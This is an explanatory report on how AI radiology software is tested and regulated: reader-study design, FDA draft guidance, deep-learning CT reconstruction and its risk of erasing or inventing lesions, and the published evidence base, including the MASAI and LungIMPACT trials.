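In a crossover study, the company randomly divides the cases into two groups. In the first session, readers interpret group A without the software and group B with it. They then take a break, called a washout period, so that they forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. In the second session, they read group A with the software and group B without it. If readers do better in the second session, perhaps from practice, this helps both conditions equally and cancels out.

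The alternative is a sequential study, in which the reader first interprets the scan alone, then sees the software's marks and may change the answer. This suits software that hospitals will use as a second reader, and it avoids the variation between a reader's sessions on different days. But the reader also gets extra time with each scan, which could improve the result even if the software were useless. Some readers may also report fewer findings in the first reading because they know help is coming. To counter this, the company can withhold the software's output for a random share of the cases and tell readers which cases those are only after the first reading.

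For each scan, readers can first make an ordinary clinical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and then rate their suspicion on a finer scale, such as 0 to 100. Each reader's ratings produce one AUC with the software and one without it, and the average change is often the main endpoint. The decisions provide sensitivity and specificity, which the FDA recommends as secondary endpoints. Both kinds of result are useful because if the software simply makes readers call back more patients, they will catch more cancers and raise more false alarms, but their AUC may not change.

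The confidence interval has to allow for two kinds of chance, because other readers or other cases would have given a somewhat different result. In simplified form, the variance of the average change in AUC is:

V(readers)/R + V(cases)/C

R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. The two V terms describe how much the change varies across readers and across cases. A full analysis also accounts for interactions between readers and cases.

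Suppose 16 readers have an average AUC of 0.82 alone and 0.85 with the software, a gain of 0.03. If the gain varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.04, the readers contribute 0.0016/16, or 0.0001, to the variance of the average gain. If the cases contribute another 0.0001, the 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.058, which narrowly excludes zero. With only four readers and the same cases, it would run from about −0.014 to 0.074, and the company could not claim an improvement. The four-reader interval would include zero even with an unlimited number of cases, because the variation between readers would remain.

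The readers should also resemble the software's future users in training and experience. Even then, average results can hide large differences between readers. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which strong radiologists still performed well with AI assistance, but weak ones did not necessarily improve. A hospital that buys software mainly to help its less experienced readers should therefore ask for results by level of experience.

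Most studies compare the software with a clinician reading alone. For software meant as a second reader, a company can also compare it with double reading, where two clinicians read each scan. This comparison is more relevant for a hospital that already uses double reading and wants to replace one of the readers.

### What the FDA's draft guidance would add

The FDA's January 2025 draft contains recommendations for applications through all three US routes. Much of the advice on test design above comes from it. It also covers what companies should tell the agency, users and the public.

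Companies would describe the training and test data in similar detail, including where and when the scans were made, how staff cleaned the data and who labelled them. They would also explain how the data represent the intended patients. If a company does not know the ethnicity of the patients in its data, for example, it should explain why and justify using the data anyway.

For validation, the draft would have the application contain the full study protocol, the statistical plan, and results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment. This breakdown goes further than the regulations for computer-aided reading, whose examples of important cohorts omit sex, age and ethnicity. But a company that makes no specific claim about a subgroup would need only "reasonable numbers of patients" from it, and the draft does not define "reasonable". Companies should also consider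 whether users understand the output, since a doctor often cannot check how a neural network reached its answer.

The label would state that the product contains AI, which scanners it works with, how the company developed and tested it, and its known limitations. It would also give accuracy with confidence intervals, including results for important subgroups. If a hospital can change the threshold, the label should give performance at each setting and explain how users can tell which one is active. This would help hospitals because a published sensitivity means little if the local system uses a different threshold.

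**Transparency.** The public summary would describe the type of model, the size and source of the data sets, the patients' demographics and how the company kept test data independent. The FDA suggests presenting this in a model card, a short structured description of the product, but does not require one. Companies could leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The agency warns that disclosing a significant risk may not be enough to control it. For example, a warning in the manual might not make a nodule detector acceptable if it missed many more cancers in women than in men.

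The public could comment on the draft until 7 April 2025. The FDA put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that the agency had moved the document to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. It may still not be finished that year, since the new priority list includes one document left over from the previous year's. As of early December 2026, the guidance still appears to be a draft.

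### Routine use, over-reliance and patients' health

Readers in a retrospective study know that their decisions will not affect any patient, and the FDA acknowledges that this may change how they read. They may also notice that the sample contains far more disease than usual and become quicker to call a finding suspicious. Since these conditions apply with and without the software, the difference between the two results is probably more reliable than either result alone. But that difference could also change in practice, because a radiologist who expects cancer in every second scan may be less likely to overlook one, and so need less help, than a tired colleague who has not seen a cancer all day.

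A standalone test cannot measure over-reliance, because no clinician takes part. A reader study can provide some evidence, since the company can check whether readers do worse with the software than without it on cases the software got wrong. But there may be few such cases. If the software misses 10 of 100 cancers, the analysis rests on 10 scans. Readers in a study also have little time to get used to the software. A radiologist who has seen it give the right answer for a year may search less carefully than one who started using it last week, and a short study cannot detect that change.

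Conditions in hospitals also differ from those in the test in ways the manufacturer does not control. A hospital may change its scan settings or start treating a different mix of patients, and such a distribution shift can lower the software's accuracy. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that testing before sale may not fully control these risks.

Stored scans provide even less evidence about the software's effect on patients' health, because doctors treated those patients without it, often years ago. Finding more cancers helps patients only if earlier treatment improves their outcomes. Some extra findings will instead lead to biopsies of harmless nodules. To measure the overall effect, researchers have to follow patients whose care involved the software and compare them with similar patients whose care did not.

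The FDA lists randomised trials among the possible designs for testing detection software, but notes that low prevalence can make such trials impractical. If 0.5% of people screened have cancer, a trial with about 100 cancers in each of two groups needs some 40,000 participants, and a trial that measures deaths would probably need many more. Companies rarely do even smaller prospective studies before sale. Sivakumar and colleagues found prospective testing in the public documents of only 33 of 717 radiology devices.

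## How is AI built into a CT scanner tested?

Software that reconstructs or enhances images does not make a diagnosis, so its manufacturer cannot test it simply by counting the cancers it finds and misses. Manufacturers instead test the images, mainly by scanning phantoms and asking radiologists to rate images of real patients. These tests are good evidence that the software makes images cleaner, but much weaker evidence that it preserves every small lesion.

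### From X-rays to an image

A CT scanner sends an X-ray beam through the patient from hundreds of angles, and detectors on the far side record how much of the beam gets through along each line. Reconstruction calculates the density at each point from these readings, called projections. CT expresses density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000.

The readings are partly random because a beam contains a limited number of photons. If a detector receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. Cutting the dose to a quarter can therefore double the noise with filtered back projection, the traditional way to reconstruct an image, as *Protocol Optimization* (2021) notes. This method sharpens each projection with a filter, called the kernel, and spreads it back across the image along the paths the X-rays took. A sharper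 kernel shows fine edges more clearly but also increases noise.

Iterative reconstruction starts with a trial image, calculates the projections that image would produce, compares them with the measured ones and corrects the image, usually repeating the process many times. It can give unreliable readings less weight and penalise speckle. When commercial versions appeared in 2009, they reduced noise by about 75% in tests on water phantoms. But when hospitals combined these methods with large dose cuts in routine abdominal scans, lesions became harder to detect.

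In deep-learning reconstruction, assumptions about what a clean image looks like come from training scans. Developers usually pair a high-quality image with a noisy version of the same scan, then adjust the network until its output from the noisy version is close to the high-quality image. The choice of high-quality image therefore affects what the network learns. According to *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality*, one of the GE and Canon networks was trained on images made with an iterative method, and the other on images made with filtered back projection.

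A trained network also reconstructs images quickly. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) timed deep-learning reconstruction on a Canon scanner at 45 seconds. The most elaborate iterative method took almost four minutes, and filtered back projection took 15 seconds.

### In the scanner, as an upgrade or as separate software

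GE sells its Deep Learning Image Reconstruction as TrueFidelity. Its neural network works on the scanner's raw data. The FDA cleared TrueFidelity in April 2019 under the CT scanner regulation, 21 CFR 892.1750. AuntMinnie's *GE gets FDA nod for deep-learning CT reconstruction* reported that GE offered it on a new scanner and as an upgrade to scanners hospitals already had.

SubtleHD for CT, from Subtle Medical, is separate software that receives finished images from any make of scanner and returns an enhanced copy. The FDA cleared it on 15 May 2026, according to 510k Database, and the company announced the clearance in June. The software falls under 892.2050, the image-processing regulation whose special controls do not require an accuracy test.

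Both products have 510(k) clearance. GE chose its own iterative method, ASiR-V, as its main predicate, while Subtle chose ClariCT.AI, another network that removes noise.

### Tests on phantoms

GE reconstructed the same raw scans with its old and new methods, so the dose was identical. Its summary, reproduced by Innolitics, lists tests including noise in uniform phantoms, sharpness around a thin tungsten wire, streaks beside dense objects and the accuracy of CT numbers. GE reports no unexpected results but publishes no figures.

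Subtle's summary, which the FDA released, is more specific. The company used three phantom designs, one of them digital, and set these criteria for the enhanced images:

| Measure | What it describes | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability index | How clearly a simulated lesion stands out | At least as high as in the original |
| Noise magnitude | Random variation in a uniform area | Significantly lower than in the original |
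| Noise texture | Whether the noise is fine or blotchy | Average and peak frequency within 0.5 cycles/mm of the original |
| Spatial resolution | How well fine detail survives | Within 1.2 line pairs/cm of the original |
| CT number accuracy | Whether densities remain correct | Within 5 HU of the original |
| Uniformity | Whether centre and edge agree | Less than 5 HU apart |

SubtleHD met all six criteria. Noise texture matters because coarse blotches can hide or imitate a lesion even when total noise is low, but the texture criterion was lenient. Some phantom scans had pixels 0.977 mm wide, which cannot represent spatial frequencies above about 0.51 cycles/mm, so almost any change in texture would have passed on those scans.

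The phantom tests also covered only images made with filtered back projection. The summary warns of "unknown performance" on images from iterative or deep-learning reconstruction, although the clearance covers CT images from any scanner.

### Model observers

A model observer is a formula that stands in for a radiologist looking for a faint object. It gives each image a score, and the detectability index, d′, measures how far apart the scores lie with and without the object:

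d′ = (mean score with object − mean score without) / standard deviation of the scores

If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to about 0.92.

FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* offers free software for this test. The software uses a channelized Hotelling observer, which reduces each image to a few numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns, much as human vision is thought to do. The observer then weights those numbers to best separate images with the object from images without it. The phantom contains four disks, ranging from 3 mm wide with a contrast of 14 HU to 10 mm wide with a contrast of 3 HU.

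A manufacturer can use the test to estimate a possible dose reduction. If the disks are as detectable with its network at half the dose as they are with filtered back projection at full dose, the estimated reduction is 50%. But the observer is given the location where each disk would appear, and the background is uniform. The FDA cautions that the result does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients.

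Xin He, an FDA scientist, objects to the tool. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), acting on He's behalf, asked the agency to withdraw it. The FDA (2026) refused in May, replying that scientists have used model observers for over two decades and that this test alone cannot support claims about particular patients or diseases. PEER's *Request for Reconsideration of Agency Response to Demand for Correction* (2026) alleges that the FDA has cleared products with dose-reduction figures of about 52% to 80%, but that studies done after the products went on sale generally support 0% to 25%.

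The FDA's defence is reasonable for a laboratory comparison of two methods, but less convincing for a percentage on a product label. A hospital could easily assume from the label that it can safely reduce its patients' radiation dose by that percentage.

### Radiologists' ratings

GE also had nine radiologists review 60 stored cases, each reconstructed with both methods and presented side by side. Three radiologists reviewed each case, rating diagnostic quality on a five-point scale and comparing sharpness and noise texture. One radiologist then checked images of low-contrast and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis.

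Subtle also used side-by-side comparisons, with 270 cases. Radiologists scored the enhanced images for usefulness and for artefacts (features created by the imaging process). Subtle concluded that its software introduces no artefacts that affect diagnosis "in any image", but its evidence was an average score, which can be good even if a few images contain a serious error.

Neither study measured how many lesions radiologists found, which makers of detection software do measure in their reader studies. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), written by FDA staff, explains why. Many imaging devices have very general indications, and the agency considers a clinical study for every possible task too burdensome, so it accepts laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. A manufacturer that wants to claim better detection of a particular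 disease has to provide data for that task.

### How a clean image can lose or invent a lesion

Filtered back projection is linear, so the image of a body with a lesion equals the image of the body alone plus the image of the lesion alone. A measurement of how the method blurs a small object in a phantom therefore applies fairly well elsewhere. A neural network is non-linear, so how it reproduces a lesion can depend on the lesion's contrast, the surrounding tissue and the noise. It may preserve a wire in plastic but erase a faint spot in a liver.

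The training goal can lead a network to remove faint lesions. Developers often train networks to minimise the mean squared error, which is lowest when the output is the average of all the clean images that could explain the noisy one, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a noisy patch comes from plain liver in 19 cases out of 20 and from a lesion 20 HU darker in the other. The output with the lowest average error is only 1 HU darker than plain liver, so the lesion almost disappears when there is one.

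Researchers have produced such losses deliberately. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes adding small details to MRI data, which a network treated as noise, producing nearly the same image as without them. Delfino and colleagues show a simulated brain lesion that vanished when a network reconstructed an MRI scan from an eighth of the usual data. A conventional method also lost the lesion, but its image was visibly poor, while the network's looked good enough for diagnosis.

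Networks can also add structures that the patient does not have. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sharpen artificially coarsened CT images. In one case it drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one. Their method compares small patches of the output with the original image and flags those that differ too much at medium levels of detail. It flagged 3.7% of patches when the test images used the same smooth kernel as the training images, and 6.5% when they used a sharp one. The test covered one patient and a research model, so these are not error rates for marketed products. Kc, Zeng and colleagues, who work at the FDA, conclude that standard phantom measurements cannot reveal such errors on patient images and that model observers assess only the specific task they are set up to perform.

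### Lesions in patients at lower doses

*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested GE's marketed product on 44 patients with known liver metastases. Each patient had three scans at different radiation doses after a single injection of contrast dye. Two radiologists looked for lesions without knowing the dose or the reconstruction method. In the table, a lesion counts as found if either radiologist saw it.

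| Scan and reconstruction | Mean dose (mGy) | Noise in the liver (HU) | Lesions up to 10 mm found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, iterative | 14.2 | 11.2 | 185 of 233 (79.4%) |
| Medium dose, deep learning | 7.8 | 8.1 | 128 of 233 (54.9%) |
| Low dose, deep learning | 5.1 | 8.8 | 105 of 233 (45.1%) |

The low-dose images had less noise than the standard ones, but the radiologists found far fewer small lesions in them. The network had removed the noise without recovering the information lost at the lower dose. At equal doses, detection did not differ significantly between the two methods, consistent with GE's claim of equivalence. The danger is therefore in using the cleaner images to justify a large dose cut. The comparison may somewhat favour the standard scans, because the radiologist who set the reference standard used them along with earlier and later imaging.

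Delfino and colleagues describe an earlier liver study with a similar result. Radiologists gave the low-dose AI images higher quality scores than the standard-dose images, but found only 136 of 161 lesions in them, compared with 159 in the standard-dose images.

Inserting artificial lesions into real scans is cheaper than scanning patients several times. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) used this approach with research networks and a model observer. Detectability fell after noise removal in all 27 runs for lesions with a contrast of 160 HU, the strongest tested. Radiologists may still find such lesions easy to see. Manufacturers could use the same method to measure detectability against real anatomy before sale.

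### Safety rules for the whole scanner

A network built into a CT scanner is part of a machine that emits radiation, so US rules for such products (21 CFR Parts 1000 to 1050) apply alongside device law. Section 1020.33, on CT, requires manufacturers to give users information on dose, noise, resolution and slice thickness. Internationally, IEC 60601-1 covers the basic safety of electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-2-44 adds requirements for CT scanners, and IEC 61223-3-5 describes image-quality tests for installed ones. None of these rules or standards sets a minimum share of lesions that radiologists must find in patients.

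In the EU, a built-in reconstruction network is normally in the same class as the scanner, IIb, because it counts as software that drives or influences a device. Software like SubtleHD, which only processes finished images, does not drive the scanner, so Rule 11 would probably put it in class IIa or higher. Annex I of the MDR requires diagnostic X-ray equipment to produce images good enough for their medical purpose while minimising radiation exposure. A manufacturer that promotes a lower dose therefore needs evidence that the images still serve that purpose.

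### When another program reads the image

Reconstruction also changes the images that detection software analyses. Tsuchiya and colleagues put artificial nodules in a chest phantom and ran a marketed Fujifilm detection program on images from four reconstruction methods. At the highest dose, the program found 84.5% of the nodules it was designed to detect with either filtered back projection or deep learning reconstruction. At the lowest dose, it found none with filtered back projection and 75% with deep learning reconstruction. In at least some of the failed scans, strong noise prevented the program from recognising the lungs.

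Deep learning helped here, but the image requirements the study lists for the detector covered slice thickness and kernel, but not dose or reconstruction method, so a hospital could have met them all and the detector could still have found nothing.

Other detectors react differently. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared four marketed products on a phantom, using filtered back projection and iterative reconstruction. All four performed better with a smooth kernel and strong iterative reconstruction. At the lowest dose, sensitivity fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in three products, while the fourth improved as the dose fell. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* found that, among people attending screening, changing the kernel affected an AI reader's sensitivity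 but not its specificity.

AI reconstruction can also change measurements. Coronary calcium scoring counts areas brighter than 130 HU, so smoothing can remove small deposits from the total. *Feasibility of deep learning-based image reconstruction using TrueFidelity for coronary calcium scoring* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found nearly identical scores in a phantom: 59.3 with filtered back projection and 59.1 with GE's network. In 113 patients, however, the median score fell from 58.4 to 49.3 on the same raw data. Most patients stayed in the same risk category, but four moved into a lower one. For patients near a category boundary, the choice of reconstruction could affect treatment.

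The public summaries for GE's network and SubtleHD describe no tests with detection software. Testing every combination would be impractical, but the maker of a detector can state which reconstruction methods it has tested. The EU's MDR requires devices intended for use together to be safe in combination, and any restrictions must be stated on the label or in the instructions. Hospitals can also reduce the risk. SubtleHD keeps the original images, so a hospital can send those to the detector and the enhanced copies to the radiologist. With a built-in network, the hospital may need to reconstruct the raw data twice to get both versions, and it should recheck the detector after a scanner upgrade even if the detector has not changed.

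## How much evidence stands behind the products on the market?

Manufacturers' files are mostly confidential, so outsiders judge products mainly from the FDA's public summaries and journal articles. Researchers who have reviewed these sources usually describe the evidence as thin, which can mean that nobody did a clinical study, that someone did one but has not made it public, or that the public study is weak. The difference matters to a buyer because a vendor can share an unpublished study immediately, while a new one may take years.

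### What the FDA's summaries contain

Lin and colleagues reviewed the FDA's decision summaries for the 691 AI devices on its list up to July 2023, 77% of them in radiology. Most summaries left out basic facts about the tests.

| Information | Devices whose summaries gave it |
|---|---:|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 305 (44.1%) |
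| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Study sites | 127 (18.4%) |
| Demographics of the people studied | 31 (4.5%) |
| Effects on patients' health | 3 (0.4%) |

The median sample size was 300, and sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160. Of the 305 devices with known study timing, 252 had only retrospective data. Six devices had a randomised trial. The paper gives this as 1.6%, which is their share of the 368 devices with a known study design. They make up 0.9% of all 691 devices.

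The three devices that the paper puts in class II despite their premarket approval may be detection software that the FDA later moved out of class III. Two of the products reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) had premarket approval: QVCAD, which marks lesions on breast ultrasound, and ClearRead Xray - Detect, which marks nodules on chest X-rays. It is unclear whether these two are among the three, but three devices make no difference to the other results.

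When a summary doesn't mention a test, the manufacturer may still have done it. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating tests that were not done from tests that were not reported. They examined FDA documents for 903 devices listed up to August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not mention the matter for the other 180. The 218 may still have had software or phantom tests.

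These categories are easy to confuse. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) reports that 24% of the same 903 devices had no clinical study and that 44% had studies that were not public. The 44% appears to be the sum of the 218 and the 180, so it would include the devices that had no study.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a clinical test. Sivakumar and colleagues found clinical tests for only 29% of radiology devices, while Windecker and colleagues found them for 56% of devices in all specialties. The mix of specialties cannot explain the gap, because radiology made up 77% of the larger sample. Even if every other device had been clinically tested, a rate of 29% in radiology would give a total of only 46%. Counts of randomised trials also vary. Lin and colleagues found six, Windecker and colleagues found 12, and a 2024 study reported by MedTech Dive found 22.

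Sivakumar and colleagues also found tests with a person using the device for 56 of 717 radiology devices, or 8%. Only six devices had testing that was clinical, prospective and included a human user. Part of the reason is that the regulation for image-processing software does not call for a reader study. Still, clinicians use most of these products themselves, and for the great majority, the public documents do not show how well clinicians perform with them.

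Newer summaries give little more detail. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024, and the summaries for fewer than a fifth of them included complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

### Where the count of three comes from

Abulibdeh and colleagues reported that only three of 1,357 devices had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and found 34 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Reviewers classified each trial by its primary endpoint, which was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, a process measure such as workflow in three, and a patient outcome in three.

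This method finds a trial only if the FDA's page on the device cites the trial's number. It usually misses trials that began after clearance or that hospitals ran on their own. The team also searched the PubMed database by device name, but the published count matches the 34 registered trials.

The largest omission is probably MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. It is on ClinicalTrials.gov and tested Transpara, a breast-screening product that the FDA has authorised, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. None of the 34 trials took place solely in one country outside the United States, so MASAI is apparently not among them, even though the paper that counted them cites an early report from it. Including MASAI might not have changed the count of three, because its primary endpoint, cancers that appear between screenings, is not on that paper's list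 of patient outcomes.

The figure is therefore a minimum, because it counts only outcome trials that a reader can trace from FDA documents. Some of the other 1,354 devices may also have been studied. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, though, since a count ten times as high would still be only about 2% of devices.

### Journal articles on products sold in Europe

European researchers have to start from published papers, because they have no equivalent of the FDA's summaries. Van Leeuwen and colleagues listed 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology in 2020 and searched for peer-reviewed studies of each. They found none for 64 products. For the other 36 they found 237 papers, about half of them independent of the vendor.

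They sorted the papers with a six-level scale adapted from a 1991 model. Levels 1 and 2 cover technical performance and standalone accuracy. Level 3 covers the effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, level 4 treatment decisions, level 5 patients' health and level 6 costs to society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the analysis for 173 products on the market in March 2023.

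| Best published evidence | 100 products, 2020 | 173 products, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64% | 34% |
| Level 1 or 2 | 18% | 35% |
| Level 3 or higher | 18% | 31% |

Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%. Dropping discontinued products explains little of this improvement, because these 85 started close to the overall average of 36%.

The papers themselves changed less. About 24% of the newer ones reached level 3 or higher, much as before, and the share with a prospective design fell from 19% to 16%, which could be due to chance. Level 3 also includes reader studies on stored scans, so the 31% of products in the bottom row is not the share tested for effects on patients' health.

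A paper on a product doesn't necessarily cover everything the product does. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists three publications for Annalise Enterprise CXR, which looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. A hospital would need to know which of those findings the papers tested.

### Missing, unpublished or weak?

The next table sorts the reviews by the claims they can support.

| Review | No clinical study was done | Evidence may exist but is not public | Public evidence is weak |
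|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | Yes, for 218 of 903 devices | Yes, for the 180 with no information | Yes, only 12 of 505 studies were randomised |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Yes, about half the summaries give no design | Yes, mostly retrospective data |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | No | Possibly, since summaries vary in completeness | Yes, 5% had prospective tests |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | No | Yes, only 12 of 34 trials had posted results | Yes, most trials measured accuracy |
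| Antonissen and colleagues | No | Yes, a third of products had no paper | Yes, mostly standalone accuracy |

In Europe, many products almost certainly have unpublished evidence behind them, since a product certified under the MDR should have a clinical evaluation. Products that manufacturers certified themselves under the older directives are harder to judge. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers AI for eye images, found no published evidence for a fifth of products and notes that some manufacturers choose not to publish the studies they submit to regulators.

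The team behind the count of three similarly concedes, in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that missing public evidence for American devices "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since the agency also receives information that clinicians cannot see. One of the team, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, advises each radiology practice to ask vendors for a trial's registration number and primary endpoint, and to ask whether the trial's patients resemble the practice's own and who was excluded.

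The third claim has the broadest support because it rests on studies anyone can read. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, covers 21 studies. Eighteen were retrospective, one was a randomised trial, and none assessed patient outcomes.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening has much better evidence than most uses of imaging AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and the MASAI trial tested whether software could reduce that work without missing more cancers. The main result appeared in The Lancet in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis excluded 19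 of them. Swedish cancer organisations and the government paid for the trial.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. MASAI tested this whole workflow, so its results do not show how much the scores and the detection support each contributed.

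The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents that analysis alongside the final one.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
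|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met this goal. But the 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

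The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, whether or not finding them prevented a later diagnosis. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With the other group's interval cancer rate, it would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%.

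In MASAI, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that double reading would have caught at a later round, when they could be harder to treat. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are more often harmless, and this is also somewhat reassuring. But some invasive cancers grow very slowly too, and Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

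The result applies most directly to programmes like Sweden's. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. MASAI also used an older version of Transpara, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure hardly changed for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings (44.5% against 45.0%).

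### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT, a large English trial with a disappointing result, tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays up the reading queue would speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that general practices had requested from five hospital groups. Each hospital switched prioritisation on or off on randomly chosen days. Qure.ai's qXR software analysed every X-ray whether prioritisation was on or off, and radiologists could always see its output, so only the place in the queue differed.

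| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---:|---:|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The reports came sooner, but patients did not get CT scans or diagnoses significantly sooner, and their cancers were not found at an earlier stage. The hospitals had limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next test, so the 13 hours gained did not noticeably shorten a process that took weeks. In an earlier, smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

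This finding bears on the US rule for triage software (CADt), which accepts a shorter wait before a doctor opens an urgent scan as evidence of effectiveness. The qXR software would have done well on that kind of measure, but the trial detected no benefit to patients. The finding may not apply to emergencies such as a collapsed lung, where hours matter more and treatment can start immediately.

LungIMPACT did not compare AI with no AI, so it cannot show whether the software helps radiologists notice cancers. The software and the radiologist's report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81%. But 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the software flagged and the radiologist reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal.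 Better use of the software might have helped these patients, although some of the flags may have concerned something other than the cancer.

A study of Google's mammography software in the National Health Service shows another way good retrospective results can mislead. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested the software on 115,973 past mammograms. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The sensitivities are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and could count cancers that surfaced long after the scan as misses. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the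 threshold for raising an alarm, so a hospital relying on the retrospective test alone would have started with the wrong setting.

Some products are on sale before any randomised trial has reported whether using them improves patients' health. Several companies, for example, sell software that measures plaque in the coronary arteries on CT. In *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that these measurements help to predict heart attacks in patients with symptoms. They found no randomised trial that had reported whether basing treatment on the measurements prevents heart attacks. TRANSFORM, a trial designed to test this, is still recruiting.

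### Does every product need an outcome trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want evidence in three stages. Before clearance, a manufacturer would test its software on varied stored data and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care. Afterwards, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and measure an outcome that matters to patients. They argue that companies will not do this on their own, because investors reward clearance and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves health.

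LungIMPACT supports the principle. It showed that the time saved by prioritising suspicious X-rays was lost at later steps. No accuracy test could have revealed this problem with an idea that sounds obviously useful. New drugs normally have to show a clinical benefit before sale, and a program that determines who gets a biopsy can affect patients as much as a drug can.

The proposed numbers are a weak point, because the size of a useful trial depends on how common the outcome is. In a breast-screening trial of 2,000 women, MASAI's rates would lead to only three or four interval cancers in total. A standard approximation gives the number of women needed in each group to detect a difference between two rare event rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of success:

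n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

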